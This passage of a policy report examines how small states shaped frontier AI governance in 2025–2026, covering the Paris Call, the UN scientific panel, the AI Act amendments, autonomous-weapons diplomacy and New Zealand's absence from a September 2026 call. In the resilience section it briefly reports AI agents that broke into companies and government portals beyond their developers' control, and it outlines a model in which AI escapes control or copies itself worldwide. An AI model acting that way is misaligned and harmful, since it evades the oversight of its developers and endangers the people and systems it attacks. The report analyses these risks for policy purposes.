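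Finland and Norway most likely made the Paris Call somewhat quicker to write and sign. Five governments had already agreed to independent evaluation and incident reporting, so France did not have to persuade them. Finland and Norway probably were not the main reason Macron acted. French officials could settle the question by saying when they began work on the text. If they started before 21 September, the September call cannot have been the original cause.

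The call did not cause the United States and China to start discussing AI safety. On 20 September, the day before the launch, senior American and Chinese officials had pledged further talks, according to The Straits Times. The United States sent its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to Macron's meeting but did not sign.

### The UN scientific panel

A small state helped to design a new UN scientific panel on AI. The panel released its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the risk of losing human control, on the day the September call was launched, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the call the same day.

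In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with members from all regions, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others could discuss the subject. The president of the General Assembly then appointed Spain and Costa Rica, a country of about five million people, to lead the negotiations on how the panel and the dialogue would work.

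Leading such negotiations, which the UN calls co-facilitating, involves collecting governments' views, proposing a text and revising it until nobody objects. The General Assembly adopted the result without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality or employer. They summarise evidence in an annual report but do not recommend policies, and they deal only with non-military AI.

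Costa Rica therefore had no part in the decision to create the panel, at least not as a co-facilitator. It could influence details the compact had left open, such as the panel's size and the limit on how many members could share a nationality. That limit helps small states because it prevents American and Chinese scientists from filling most of the seats. But any country leading the talks would have needed a text acceptable to developing countries, which form a majority at the UN, and they would probably have insisted on something similar.

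The drafting did matter in one respect, because the resolution left the panel's appointments to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In February 2026 the United States voted against the 40 proposed members and lost by 117 votes to two, so the panel could start work without American approval.

But the panel cannot make the United States cooperate. It has no right to test models, so its experts depend on published research and on what developers choose to tell them. Guterres encouraged frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). A brief on loss of control is more persuasive if its authors have seen confidential test results, which only the developers or a few well-connected institutes can provide.

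### Chairing the Global Dialogue

Two small states, Estonia and El Salvador, chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. The resolution had already set the Dialogue's purpose and asked for a summary by the chairs instead of a negotiated agreement. Because states do not negotiate the summary, it can draw attention to an issue that large states would have kept out of a joint text, but it also commits nobody.

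A chairs' summary can include an idea that one determined opponent could remove from a negotiated text. If 150 governments speak and 40 of them ask for a way to report AI incidents, the chairs can record that many governments supported it. A diplomat can quote that sentence at the next meeting, but a government that opposed the idea can ignore it just as easily.

Estonia gained contacts and experience from the role and has since raised the subject elsewhere. Before a meeting of EU leaders in November 2026, Finland and Estonia sent a letter asking for European measures to respond to serious AI incidents and for an independent ability to evaluate the most advanced models. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Hungary, which has about 9.5 million people, had separately proposed a network of national contacts for cases where a developer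 loses control of a model. Hungary also wanted a team of evaluators who already had security clearance.

These requests are more specific than the September call and go to a body that can act on them. After the leaders met in Dublin on 13 November, António Costa, who chairs their meetings, spoke mainly about funding for European AI, but he also called for clear oversight and named the G7, the G20 and the UN as places to discuss safety. The leaders plan to return to the subject on 5 February 2027, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026), which mentions no decision on a response plan.

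Finland and Estonia also want public and private investment in European frontier models, partly to give Europe more influence over AI. This could help safety, because the EU would have a frontier developer under its direct authority. But it would also add another competitor to the AI race, and governments that had paid for a European model might be reluctant to delay its release.

### The AI Playbook for Small States

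Singapore and Rwanda launched the AI Playbook for Small States at the UN in September 2024. It collects advice and examples from members of the Digital Forum of Small States, a branch of the Forum of Small States. Rwanda has about 14 million people, which is too many for it to count as a small state in this report.

The playbook covers problems such as finding skilled staff and deciding how to govern AI with few resources. Before hiring consultants, the government of a country with a million people can use it to see what a similar country tried. Larger states did not have to approve the text, so it could be written for small administrations without bargaining over every sentence.

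This freedom also means that the playbook places no duties on anyone. It is mainly about using AI well at home, which does little to make a frontier model safer. Its success would show up in national policies, for example if a Caribbean government set up an incident office based on another member's experience. There seems to be no public count of governments that have used it this way.

The project probably also made it easier for Singapore to propose an agreement and ask for support from the dozens of countries it has helped with practical problems. If UN members ever negotiate the convention that Singapore's foreign minister has suggested, this may help Singapore more than any chapter of the playbook.

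### Cyprus and the changes to the AI Act

Cyprus, with about a million people, chaired the Council of the EU from January to June 2026. In that time, EU governments and the European Parliament agreed to amend the AI Act. The main change postponed duties due to start on 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or controls access to education.

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, after companies had complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready. The leaders of France and Germany had also publicly asked for a delay. When Cyprus took the chair, the Commission, the largest members and much of industry already wanted to postpone the duties.

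Under Cyprus's chairmanship, the Council changed the form of the delay. The Commission had wanted the duties to start a few months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Council removed the link to the standards and made those latest dates the fixed start dates. Companies could then plan for a known date, and the Commission lost the power to start the duties earlier.

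The governments also backed a new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The scandal over such images made with Grok in January 2026 had created strong demand for a ban, and the European Parliament also wanted one, along with fixed dates. So it is hard to identify any part of the final law that exists because Cyprus, rather than another country, was in the chair.

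Cyprus's clearest contribution was finishing the negotiations on time. If they had run past 2 August, companies would have had to comply with duties that governments were about to postpone. A chair decides when diplomats meet and which compromise they discuss next, so a slow or careless chair could have missed the deadline. But most competent chairs will finish on time when almost everyone wants a deal by the same date.

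The effect on frontier AI was small because the amendments left the duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models mostly unchanged. Slovenia had first brought this subject into the draft Act during its own presidency.

### Austria, Costa Rica and autonomous weapons

Of all AI issues, small states have worked longest on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The talks on these weapons are the best available test of whether years of non-binding AI texts lead to binding law, though rules on them would not make frontier models safer in general.

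Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, under a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Russia and India have opposed a new treaty, while many countries in Latin America and Africa want one. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

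In February 2023, Costa Rica tried to build support outside Geneva by hosting a conference of Latin American and Caribbean states, where more than 30 governments called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty. Several of them, including Brazil and Mexico, had wanted one for years, but Costa Rica also brought in smaller countries that had rarely spoken on the subject and gave them a common position. Caribbean and West African governments held similar meetings over the next 14 months.

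Austria, with about nine million people, moved part of the debate on autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, which Austria had drafted, by 152 votes to four, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted for it and Russia voted against. The resolution asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views.

A second Austrian resolution, passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to three, led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. These were open to all UN members, so more than 60 countries that do not belong to the Geneva treaty could also take part. Most of those are small or poor countries that had no vote in Geneva.

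Austria did not change the position of the main opponents. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons avoided opening treaty negotiations because they had to attract countries that still preferred the Geneva talks. Austria could probably have won a majority for a bolder text, but it would have lost the support of some countries that develop these weapons. It chose broad support but still lost the United States, which voted against its third resolution in November 2025. The General Assembly's disarmament committee passed that resolution by 156 votes to five.

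The American reversal followed a change of president, as did American support for Ireland's nuclear resolution and the Christchurch Call, but this time the change worked against the small state. Austria's 2025 resolution won more votes than its 2023 resolution but lost the support of the United States, which has the world's most powerful armed forces.

The Geneva talks did make some progress on content. By September 2025, a group of 42 countries considered the Dutch chair's draft good enough to start negotiations. The draft separates weapons that states should ban from those they should restrict, for example by limiting where and for how long a weapon may operate. If governments ever agree to negotiate, they can start from this draft, though the non-binding talks that led to it have taken more than a decade.

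Guterres had asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026, but by the end of October that year they had not begun formal negotiations. The Geneva group's mandate ends with a review conference in November 2026, where any country can block the next step. If one does, Austria and its allies could ask the General Assembly to start negotiations by majority vote. They would probably get a treaty sooner that way, but, like the nuclear ban, it would probably not include the countries whose weapons worry them most.

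## Why did New Zealand stay out of the September 2026 call?

New Zealand did not sign the September 2026 call at its launch, even though it had organised an appeal of this kind before, the Christchurch Call of 2019. Norway, Finland, Singapore, Denmark and Ireland, which each have roughly as many people as New Zealand, all signed at the launch.

On 21 September, 173 of the United Nations' 193 members, including most small states, did not sign the call, so a missing signature needs little explanation by itself. But five countries of New Zealand's size did sign, so population alone cannot explain its absence.

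### Did it sign later?

Nine more countries signed soon after the launch, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, which does not name them. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports that leaders from 31 countries took part in the follow-up meeting on 28 October. Romania's foreign minister was there, although Romania had not signed at the launch. It is unclear whether New Zealand signed late or attended the meeting. If it did sign, this section has to explain a delay of some weeks rather than a refusal.

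New Zealand has joined late before. It did not sign the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risks in November 2023 but adopted it on 23 October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert. ITP's *Responsible AI toolkits launched as nations release the Bletchley Declaration on AI* suggests that New Zealand may have been absent because it was waiting for a new government. New Zealanders had voted in October 2023, and the new coalition signed its agreements on 24 November, three weeks after the summit. That could explain the missed launch, but the new government then took another eleven months to join.

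The 2026 call launched on 21 September, less than seven weeks before the election, while Prime Minister Christopher Luxon still had his full powers. The final count on 27 November gave his National Party and its two partners 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority. The centrist Opportunity Party won seven seats and holds the balance of power, as ETV Bharat's *Deadlocked Final Result In New Zealand's Election* (2026) reports. Luxon's government stayed on as a caretaker, which cannot take significant decisions alone except in an emergency, according to *Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026).

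By 27 November the election had not led to a new position on the call, though it still could. To govern, Luxon needs both ACT, whose leader doubts that New Zealand can influence AI rules, and Opportunity, whose leader wants the government to take a lead on standards for using AI.

### What New Zealand has signed

New Zealand's earlier decisions show whether it usually avoids statements about AI, or usually does what the United States does.

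| Text | United States | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Joined in October 2024 |
| Two summit texts on military AI, 2023 and 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Seoul statement on severe risks, May 2024 | Signed | Signed |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| September 2026 call | Did not sign | Did not sign at launch |

New Zealand has not consistently engaged or stayed out. *The AI guardrails schism* (Griffin, 2025) lists it among the countries that signed in Paris when the United States and Britain would not. But the reporter Phil Pennington found that New Zealand endorsed neither text from the summits on military AI, although its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence group (the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia) did. It sent one person to those summits, while Australia sent about six. A member of an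 international commission on military AI told Pennington that New Zealand seemed less and less engaged with the problem. The government disagreed and said its voice was clear.

The UK government's published list of signatories to the Seoul statement includes New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland but not Norway. Anyone comparing similar countries in May 2024 would have asked why Norway stayed out.

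### Growth first

In mid-2024, New Zealand's cabinet chose "light-touch" regulation of AI, preferring to use existing laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection, rather than write a separate AI act. It would introduce new rules mainly to help innovation or address acute risks. The national AI strategy of July 2025 kept this approach. It is an economic plan to get businesses to adopt AI, and it leaves building the largest models to others.

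In an interview for interest.co.nz's *Unpacking AI*, Luxon called AI "a massive opportunity" and argued that a country making only average progress would fall behind. His government has dealt with the dangers of frontier models partly through its closest partners. NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* describes how, on 23 June 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre and its Five Eyes counterparts urged organisations to prepare for cyberattacks that use frontier AI. This advice was about resilience and asked nothing of the UN.

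On the same day, officials advised ministers to endorse a very different international text, a joint statement promoting "pro-innovation regulation". The US State Department had launched Pax Silica, a group of countries cooperating on AI supply chains, in December 2025. It invited New Zealand to observe a summit in Washington on condition that New Zealand endorse the statement. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade later released the officials' briefing, *New Zealand invited to attend Pax Silica Summit as an observer* (2026), but the released copy does not record what the ministers decided.

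One reason the officials gave was that the statement was broadly consistent with New Zealand's "non-regulatory approach to AI development". They also said the country would probably rely on American models, and its diplomats could use the summit to ask about access to frontier AI, including early access. They noted that the US government had recently limited access to models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Observing would need no new money, they said, but deeper involvement would probably take resources from other work.

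In the released text, officials treated New Zealand's size as a practical matter of limited staff and dependence on foreign suppliers, and never argued that the country was too small to make a difference. But the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade withheld several passages, mostly under exemptions for international relations and candid advice, so officials may have had other reasons or some doubts.

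### Who says New Zealand is too small?

Politicians make the irrelevance argument more clearly. David Seymour, the leader of ACT, said during the campaign that New Zealand could take its own position on AI and even regulate within its borders. But he thought it unrealistic to expect to influence how the industry is regulated, and said "our best play is to be a fast follower", according to the Otago Daily Times' *AI enters election campaign arena*. He also acknowledged the danger, recalling that he had learned as an engineering student that by about 2035 machine intelligence might reproduce itself and do things people could not control.

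Following quickly is a sensible plan when other countries write rules that New Zealand can copy, such as a ban on sexual deepfakes. It suits a joint appeal less well, because the appeal is meant to persuade larger states to make rules that don't yet exist. If every small government waits, those rules may never be written. A fast follower also needs staff who can tell which foreign rules work. Seymour partly accepted this need when he said somebody in government should be in charge of AI policy.

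Winston Peters, the foreign minister, made a related argument in January 2026, when the government declined Donald Trump's invitation to join his Board of Peace. Peters said that several states had already stepped forward and that New Zealand would not add significant value, RNZ (2026) reports. The same doubt about the value of one more member could apply to any large coalition. The refusal also shows that this government was willing to turn down an American president.

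### Labour, researchers and voters

Labour, the main opposition party, published an AI plan on 9 September 2026, twelve days before the call launched. The party's *Election 2026* (2026) attacked National's light-touch approach for leaving too many decisions to large technology companies. Labour promised an Office of AI to coordinate policy and a senior minister accountable for the work. FutureFive's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) adds that the office would sit in the prime minister's department and use existing resources. Labour also wanted to align standards with Australia and work with Pacific countries on safety and security.

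Most of the plan was about how people use AI in New Zealand, including copyright, deepfakes, public services and the cost of data centres. Even so, the office would have given foreign governments an obvious place to send a proposed joint statement. A Labour government might have signed, especially since Australia did, but the plan did not commit it to an international institution or to testing frontier models.

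Researchers asked for a similar body. Andrew Lensen, who lectures on AI at Victoria University of Wellington, said he would love to see a global agreement to slow AI but found it hard to imagine in the current political climate (Tribe, 2026, *Should we put the brakes on AI?*). He wanted an AI institute like Australia's, and thought New Zealand should regain its moral leadership and join forces with middle powers. *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that other academics in computing and law agreed that a global pact would be difficult. They put more weight on domestic oversight and existing harms, but also wanted New Zealand to have a stronger voice abroad. *Prioritise the greatest risks* (Gillespie, 2026) also called for a stronger strategy on global AI risk.

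Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers on catastrophic risk, argued in the journal Policy Quarterly in 2017 that New Zealand needed policies to anticipate and reduce catastrophic risks from AI. They proposed a dedicated policy team to apply foreign research to New Zealand and work out how the country could best contribute to global solutions. Such a team could have advised ministers on whether to join the September 2026 call. Without one, the question would have gone to officials with other responsibilities.

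Public opinion does not seem to have held the government back. Lensen said New Zealanders are among the heaviest users of AI and, in repeated surveys, among the most worried about it. When KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed 47 countries for a 2025 report, only about a third of New Zealanders were willing to trust AI and about four in five thought it needed regulation. People who want regulation may not support a new UN institution, and worrying about AI may not change how they vote. But Luxon had little reason to fear that signing would be unpopular.

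### Five countries of the same size

The table compares New Zealand with the five similar countries that signed. Income is approximate GDP per person in 2024. Ireland's figure is inflated because it includes large profits of foreign companies.

| Country | Population | Income | Alliances | EU or EEA | Capacity to test frontier models | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 5.3 million | $49,000 | Australia, Five Eyes | Neither | No AI institute | General policy of adoption and light regulation |
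| Norway | 5.6 million | $87,000 | NATO | EEA | AI Norway, at an early stage | Governments should step in when makers fear losing control |
| Finland | 5.6 million | $53,000 | NATO | EU | EU's AI Office | Cooperation is better than competing or withdrawing |
| Singapore | 6 million | $91,000 | No formal alliance | Neither | Its own AI safety institute | Risks cross borders, so safeguards need cooperation |
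| Denmark | 6 million | $71,000 | NATO | EU | EU's AI Office | Those in the call |
| Ireland | 5.5 million | $110,000 | Neutral | EU | EU's AI Office | Those in the call |

Lack of money probably doesn't explain why New Zealand stayed out. It is the poorest of the six, but only slightly poorer than Finland, and signing costs almost nothing. Moldova and Kenya, which are far poorer, signed too.

Testing capacity does not explain the difference between the countries well either. Norway and Britain agreed only on 12 November 2026 to explore closer cooperation on testing between AI Norway and Britain's AI Security Institute (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Norway had launched the call seven weeks earlier. A country that cannot test models can still ask for independent evaluation, and it has more reason to do so.

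### Which differences fit?

The most obvious difference is that four of the five signatories belong to the European Union or the European Economic Area. Because of the EU's AI Act, their leaders could sign without departing from their policy at home. A New Zealand minister who signed would have been calling for mandatory tests abroad while opposing special AI rules at home. But Singapore, which relies mainly on voluntary guidance, also signed, and Sweden, Austria and Lithuania, which are in the EU, did not sign at the launch.

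Fear of offending the United States is a weaker explanation. Norway, Finland and Denmark rely on American protection against Russia, whereas the United States suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand in 1986 after New Zealand barred nuclear-armed ships. Australia and Canada, which are in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with New Zealand and the United States, signed the call.

A more specific version of this explanation is that New Zealand wanted early access to American models. By June 2026 officials were worried about access, and a government asking Washington for a favour might avoid an appeal that Washington had not joined. But Finland, Norway, Singapore, Australia and the United Arab Emirates were already in Pax Silica, and all five signed the call. They did not think they would lose their place by signing. New Zealand was still outside the group and might have felt less secure,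 though the released advice does not link Pax Silica to the call, which did not exist when the advice was written.

Diplomatic ties explain some of the signatures. Norway and Finland wrote the text, so their signatures don't help explain why an invited country would accept. Denmark is a close Nordic partner of both. Singapore and Ireland are therefore the more independent comparisons. Singapore had a long record of proposing international rules on AI, and its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in the post announcing his support that cross-border risks required international cooperation, The Straits Times reports.

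Australia, New Zealand's closest ally, also had a reason to sign that did not apply to Luxon. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was on his way to New York to campaign for a seat on the UN Security Council and wanted middle-sized countries to have more say over AI, according to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*. Luxon was about to fight a very close election at home.

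The election may therefore have mattered, since none of the other five countries was weeks from a general election. But an election does not make signing impossible, as Latvia's president signed twelve days before his country's parliamentary election, although he was not a candidate in it.

The Pax Silica briefing is evidence against a staff shortage as the reason New Zealand stayed out, although a shortage would fit its small delegation to the military AI summits and its lack of an AI office. The American invitation arrived on 16 June, and a week later officials had a recommendation ready and asked two ministers to decide by the next day. So the government could prepare a decision on an AI statement within about a week when it saw a benefit, such as talks about access to models.

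The most plausible explanation is that signing offered Luxon's government little that it wanted. Its AI policy focused on adoption and growth, one of its party leaders thought New Zealand could not shape foreign rules, and no minister or office was responsible for arguing otherwise. The call also came during an election campaign. On this account, size mattered indirectly, as a reason ministers gave for not trying. This is still a guess, because the evidence includes no record of a discussion of the call, or of Norway or Finland asking New Zealand to join before the launch.

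### Switzerland

Switzerland was also absent from the first list of signatories, which Finland's president published. It has about nine million people and an income per person of roughly $104,000. It had signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul statement, so it had no general objection to statements about severe risks.

Swiss AI policy resembles New Zealand's in one respect. In February 2025 the Swiss government decided against a general AI law like the EU's. It chose to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which mainly protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to change existing laws where necessary, mostly sector by sector. It planned to consult on a draft by the end of 2026. Switzerland benefits from the EU's rules on frontier developers' conduct without having adopted them.

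A lack of expertise is a much less plausible explanation in the Swiss case. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model they had trained themselves. Apertus is well behind the frontier, but a country that can build it has people who understand how such models work.

It is unclear why Switzerland stayed out at the launch, or whether it joined later. It might have wanted to remain an acceptable host for American and Chinese officials, since Geneva hosted the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 and is due to host the next AI summit in 2027. But Singapore also wants to be a meeting place for the two powers, and it signed. The Swiss government may instead have wanted more time to consult, because its ministers make decisions collectively.

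Switzerland also stayed out, though it is not poor, had no election approaching and does not lack experts. This weakens explanations of New Zealand's choice that rely on those factors, but the two governments could have had entirely different reasons. The main thing they share is that both are outside the EU and the EEA, which is also true of Singapore.

### How little six cases can prove

New Zealand's small population is not enough to explain why it stayed out of the call, because Norway, Finland, Singapore, Denmark and Ireland also have about five million people and all signed. Comparing these six countries cannot show which of New Zealand's other features mattered, because they differ in more ways than there are countries to compare.

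A false explanation can easily appear by chance. Suppose a researcher checks twenty unrelated features, and each country has a 50 percent chance of having any given one. The chance that only New Zealand has a particular feature, or that only New Zealand lacks it, is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32. The chance that at least one of the twenty distinguishes New Zealand from the other five countries this way is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or about 47 percent. Real features also tend to occur together. In this group, EU membership, closeness to Finland and closeness to Russia overlap so much that their effects are nearly impossible to separate.

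Adding more countries to the comparison would help explain New Zealand's absence, particularly small states outside Europe that declined an invitation. The advice ministers received on the call would help more, and anyone can request it under New Zealand's official information law. If a memo recommended that Luxon decline because his signature would make no difference, that would support the irrelevance argument. If officials warned about access to American models, dependence would look more important. There may be no memo, which would suggest that nobody in government had looked at the call closely.

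## Should a small state try to influence frontier AI or prepare for it?

A government with few specialists has to decide whether they should join talks that might change how American and Chinese companies build models, or protect hospitals, banks and power grids from whatever those companies release. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues for something close to the second choice in a January 2026 essay. He wrote it about middle powers and for AI safety advocates, so parts of the argument need adjusting before a small state's government can use it.

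### Leicht's argument

Safety advocates outside the United States have promoted national laws, lobbied ministers and collected support for treaties. Leicht thinks all these efforts are based on the mistaken idea that other countries can be used to influence American developers. He thinks the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is well designed, but doubts it adds much to the transparency California already requires. He is harsher about a campaign at the UN for "red lines", or limits that no developer may cross, and suspects that most of the people with real power over AI have never heard of it.

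Leicht also expects outside pressure to become less effective. Foreign rules work best while politicians pay little attention, because mid-level officials settle the technical details, companies organise around the rules, and undoing them later is expensive. Europe's privacy law may have succeeded this way. AI is now too prominent for that, and the US government watches for foreign rules that bind American companies. He doubts that a Democratic administration would welcome them either.

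Leicht then argues that these attempts do harm. American opponents can dismiss a safety proposal as "European-style". When advocates say they want to use treaties to constrain the United States, the US government becomes more suspicious of any such treaty. In their own countries, advocates ask governments to use scarce influence for the benefit of the whole world, and ministers may wonder whether these people care about the national interest. Leicht's example is advocates' reluctance to support European computing capacity and frontier models for fear of adding another competitor to the race.

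Finally, safety advocates could do more good by helping their own countries prepare. Criminals may target rich countries whose governments have neglected their defences, and a government that cannot regulate the models has to pay for protection instead. AI could also move income from local workers to American companies, and other governments are much less able than the US government to tax those companies and redistribute the money. If military AI spreads unevenly, a country that is temporarily ahead might attack a rival. Leicht thinks safety advocates understand these problems better than most officials do and should help to write national AI strategies.

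He sees one way a small state could still gain influence. If it becomes stronger by pursuing its own interests, it may later have something to bargain with. Countries in the semiconductor supply chain already have such leverage, though he thinks using it would be economic suicide.

### Is the case stronger for small states?

Leicht's doubts about leverage apply more strongly to small states, because most have neither a large market nor an important place in the chip supply chain. They also have fewer specialists, so each one they send abroad leaves a bigger gap at home.

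His point about reputation applies less well to small states. A campaign group can lose credibility by seeming to put the world before its own country. But when Singapore's foreign minister asks for international rules, few Singaporeans would accuse him of neglecting the national interest, because small states depend on such rules more than large ones do. An appeal from Estonia is also unlikely to anger many American voters. The risk for Estonia is offending the US government, which protects it against Russia.

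The trade-off also depends on what the state does. Leicht's argument is a strong reason not to chair a UN negotiation for a year, which might occupy a government's only AI specialist, but it is hardly a reason not to sign a declaration.

Few writers consider small states separately. *AI in U.S.-China Rivalry* (Colmenarez, 2025) discusses policies for them, but its subject is military competition between the two great powers.

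### What resilience cannot do

The main objection to Leicht is that the worst outcomes would overwhelm any national defence. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that access to AI will largely determine which countries have power. In its model, once AI does most AI research, the leading country's systems improve fastest, so its lead keeps growing. Unless countries coordinate to stop dangerous development, the race ends in one country's dominance, a major war or loss of control of AI. Other countries are safe only if a superpower wins without a devastating war, keeps control of its own systems and chooses to respect weaker countries. National defensive measures, such as better protection for Norway's hospitals, would not make any of these conditions more likely.

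Whether this defeats the case for resilience depends on how capable the uncontrolled system is. The agents that broke into companies and government portals in 2026 were out of their developers' control in a limited sense, and well-protected servers would have stopped some of them. Such protection would not stop a system that could outwit every defender and copy itself around the world.

Leicht could accept all of this and still advise a small state to prepare, because a worse danger doesn't give the state more influence over it. The disagreement is then about whether the state's chance of influence exceeds the break-even level, which was 1 in 25,000 in the main example above.

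The other objection is that governments have to start early if they want rules later. Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wrote in November 2025 that political interest in AI safety rises and falls. An incident could revive it, so she wanted people to have policies ready (Whittlestone, *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*). Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, similarly thinks that a durable system of AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis. Until then, the United States has no incentive to accept international limits, and China cannot accept inspectors who would see confidential model weights. If both are right, a small state's years of unsuccessful diplomacy could become useful after a crisis.

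### Who did the events of 2026 support?

Whittlestone's forecast was a good one. Within a year, AI agents had broken into outside systems and 20 governments had signed the September call. The call seems to have taken only about two weeks to organise, so a government does not need years of preparation to produce a declaration, though it does need preparation to test a model or handle incident reports. These events are therefore a stronger reason to build that capacity early than to collect signatures early.

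Leicht was largely right to be pessimistic about restraint. There is no clear case in 2026 of a small state getting a developer to delay or weaken a frontier model. According to Gideon Rachman's column in The Straits Times, *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed nothing of significance when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, two months after the September call. When the American government did act, it seems to have done so out of its own alarm. After Anthropic's Mythos model turned out to be unusually good at finding flaws in software, Donald Trump signed an order asking developers, on a voluntary basis, to let American agencies test models for 30 days before release.

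Small states did better when they asked for information. OpenAI promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore, and several developers accepted common incident reporting in the Paris Call. These promises are weak, but a small government can use them. Leicht underrates this kind of influence.

There is also little sign so far of the backlash he feared. The United States does not seem to have punished any signatory of the September call, and it sent its treasury secretary to the Paris meeting. Perhaps the demands in both texts were too modest to provoke anyone.

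### Protecting computers and people

In 2017 a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, disrupted hospitals across England and reached more than 200,000 systems worldwide before a young researcher found a way to switch it off. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) cites the case because AI could make such attacks easier. Google had recently reported that criminals used AI to find a flaw in its software.

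Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own code, but somebody then has to fix them. If a model finds 500 flaws a month in a government's systems and the staff can fix 50, the backlog grows by 450 a month, and an attacker with a similar model can find the same flaws. A small state with old systems and few engineers may therefore gain more from another engineer than from a better model. It can also retire software that nobody updates, keep backups that an intruder cannot reach, and log network activity to detect break-ins.

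A frontier AI model might help someone make a dangerous pathogen. A small state cannot change the model, but it can make the pathogen harder to produce. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check whether an order matches a known pathogen, and a government can require the laboratories it funds to buy only from companies that check. This does not stop someone from ordering elsewhere under a false name, so the state also needs to notice an outbreak quickly. It can test wastewater and have hospitals report unusual infections. It can also store masks for health workers.

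Whittlestone suggests using AI to develop vaccines, which may also appeal to ministers who mainly want economic growth. Most small states would need partners to do this. Vaccines also protect people from natural diseases, so they can be worth paying for even if AI never helps anyone make a biological weapon.

### Access that another government controls

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos so they could find flaws before attackers did. By early June 2026, about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had access, including energy, water and health providers. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. The affected countries the article names, such as France, Japan and Australia, are all much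 larger than a small state, and several are American allies.

G7 leaders met in France from 15 to 17 June and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would restore access for approved foreign users. They wanted to strengthen cyber defences against rivals such as China. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that the United States would benefit too, because nobody would buy American AI that Washington could shut off at any moment (Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The summit ended without an agreement on access, though the US government later lifted the restrictions.

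No small state belongs to the G7, but the partners under discussion could be companies as well as countries, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. An Icelandic power company might then qualify based on its own security, even if Iceland had nothing to offer Washington in return. The government could help by finding out what vetting the scheme would require and preparing a few important operators for it.

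Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting* suggests that countries should make themselves useful to the United States by hosting data centres, adopting AI widely and investing in AI companies. A few rich small states can do some of this. But investing does not guarantee early access to new models, as Singapore's experience with Anthropic shows.

A state may also have to make concessions in return for access. *Capability club*, from the European foreign policy institute ECFR, notes that the United States has used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain. Leicht has since argued that Europe should combine its industrial strengths with American frontier models. Caffarra's *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) replies that this would leave Europe even more dependent on the American companies.

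Countries could instead build a frontier model together, sharing the large one-time cost of training and then each running the model on its own computers. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, forecasts that training costs will reach several billion dollars within a few years. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht estimates that a whole programme would cost about $500 billion over four years. If 700 million people shared that cost equally, each would pay about $180 a year. Estonia would pay about $250 million a year and would probably have little say in the project.

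Open-weight models are the least expensive way for a small state to prepare for losing access to foreign AI. According to *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, these models have consistently come close to the frontier within months. The institute concludes that countries outside the United States and China can only choose between forms of "managed dependency". A small state could keep a tested open-weight model on its own servers, where no foreign government could switch it off, and use it if a foreign supplier withdraws a better one.

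### A plan for an AI emergency

The June cut-off was a small emergency because organisations lost a defensive tool at short notice. A plan should cover such a loss as well as an attack. It should name the official who may disconnect a system and the person to call at night at each developer, and set out how a hospital would work if its software stopped. Officials then need to rehearse the plan, preferably with the companies that run the power grid and the phone network.

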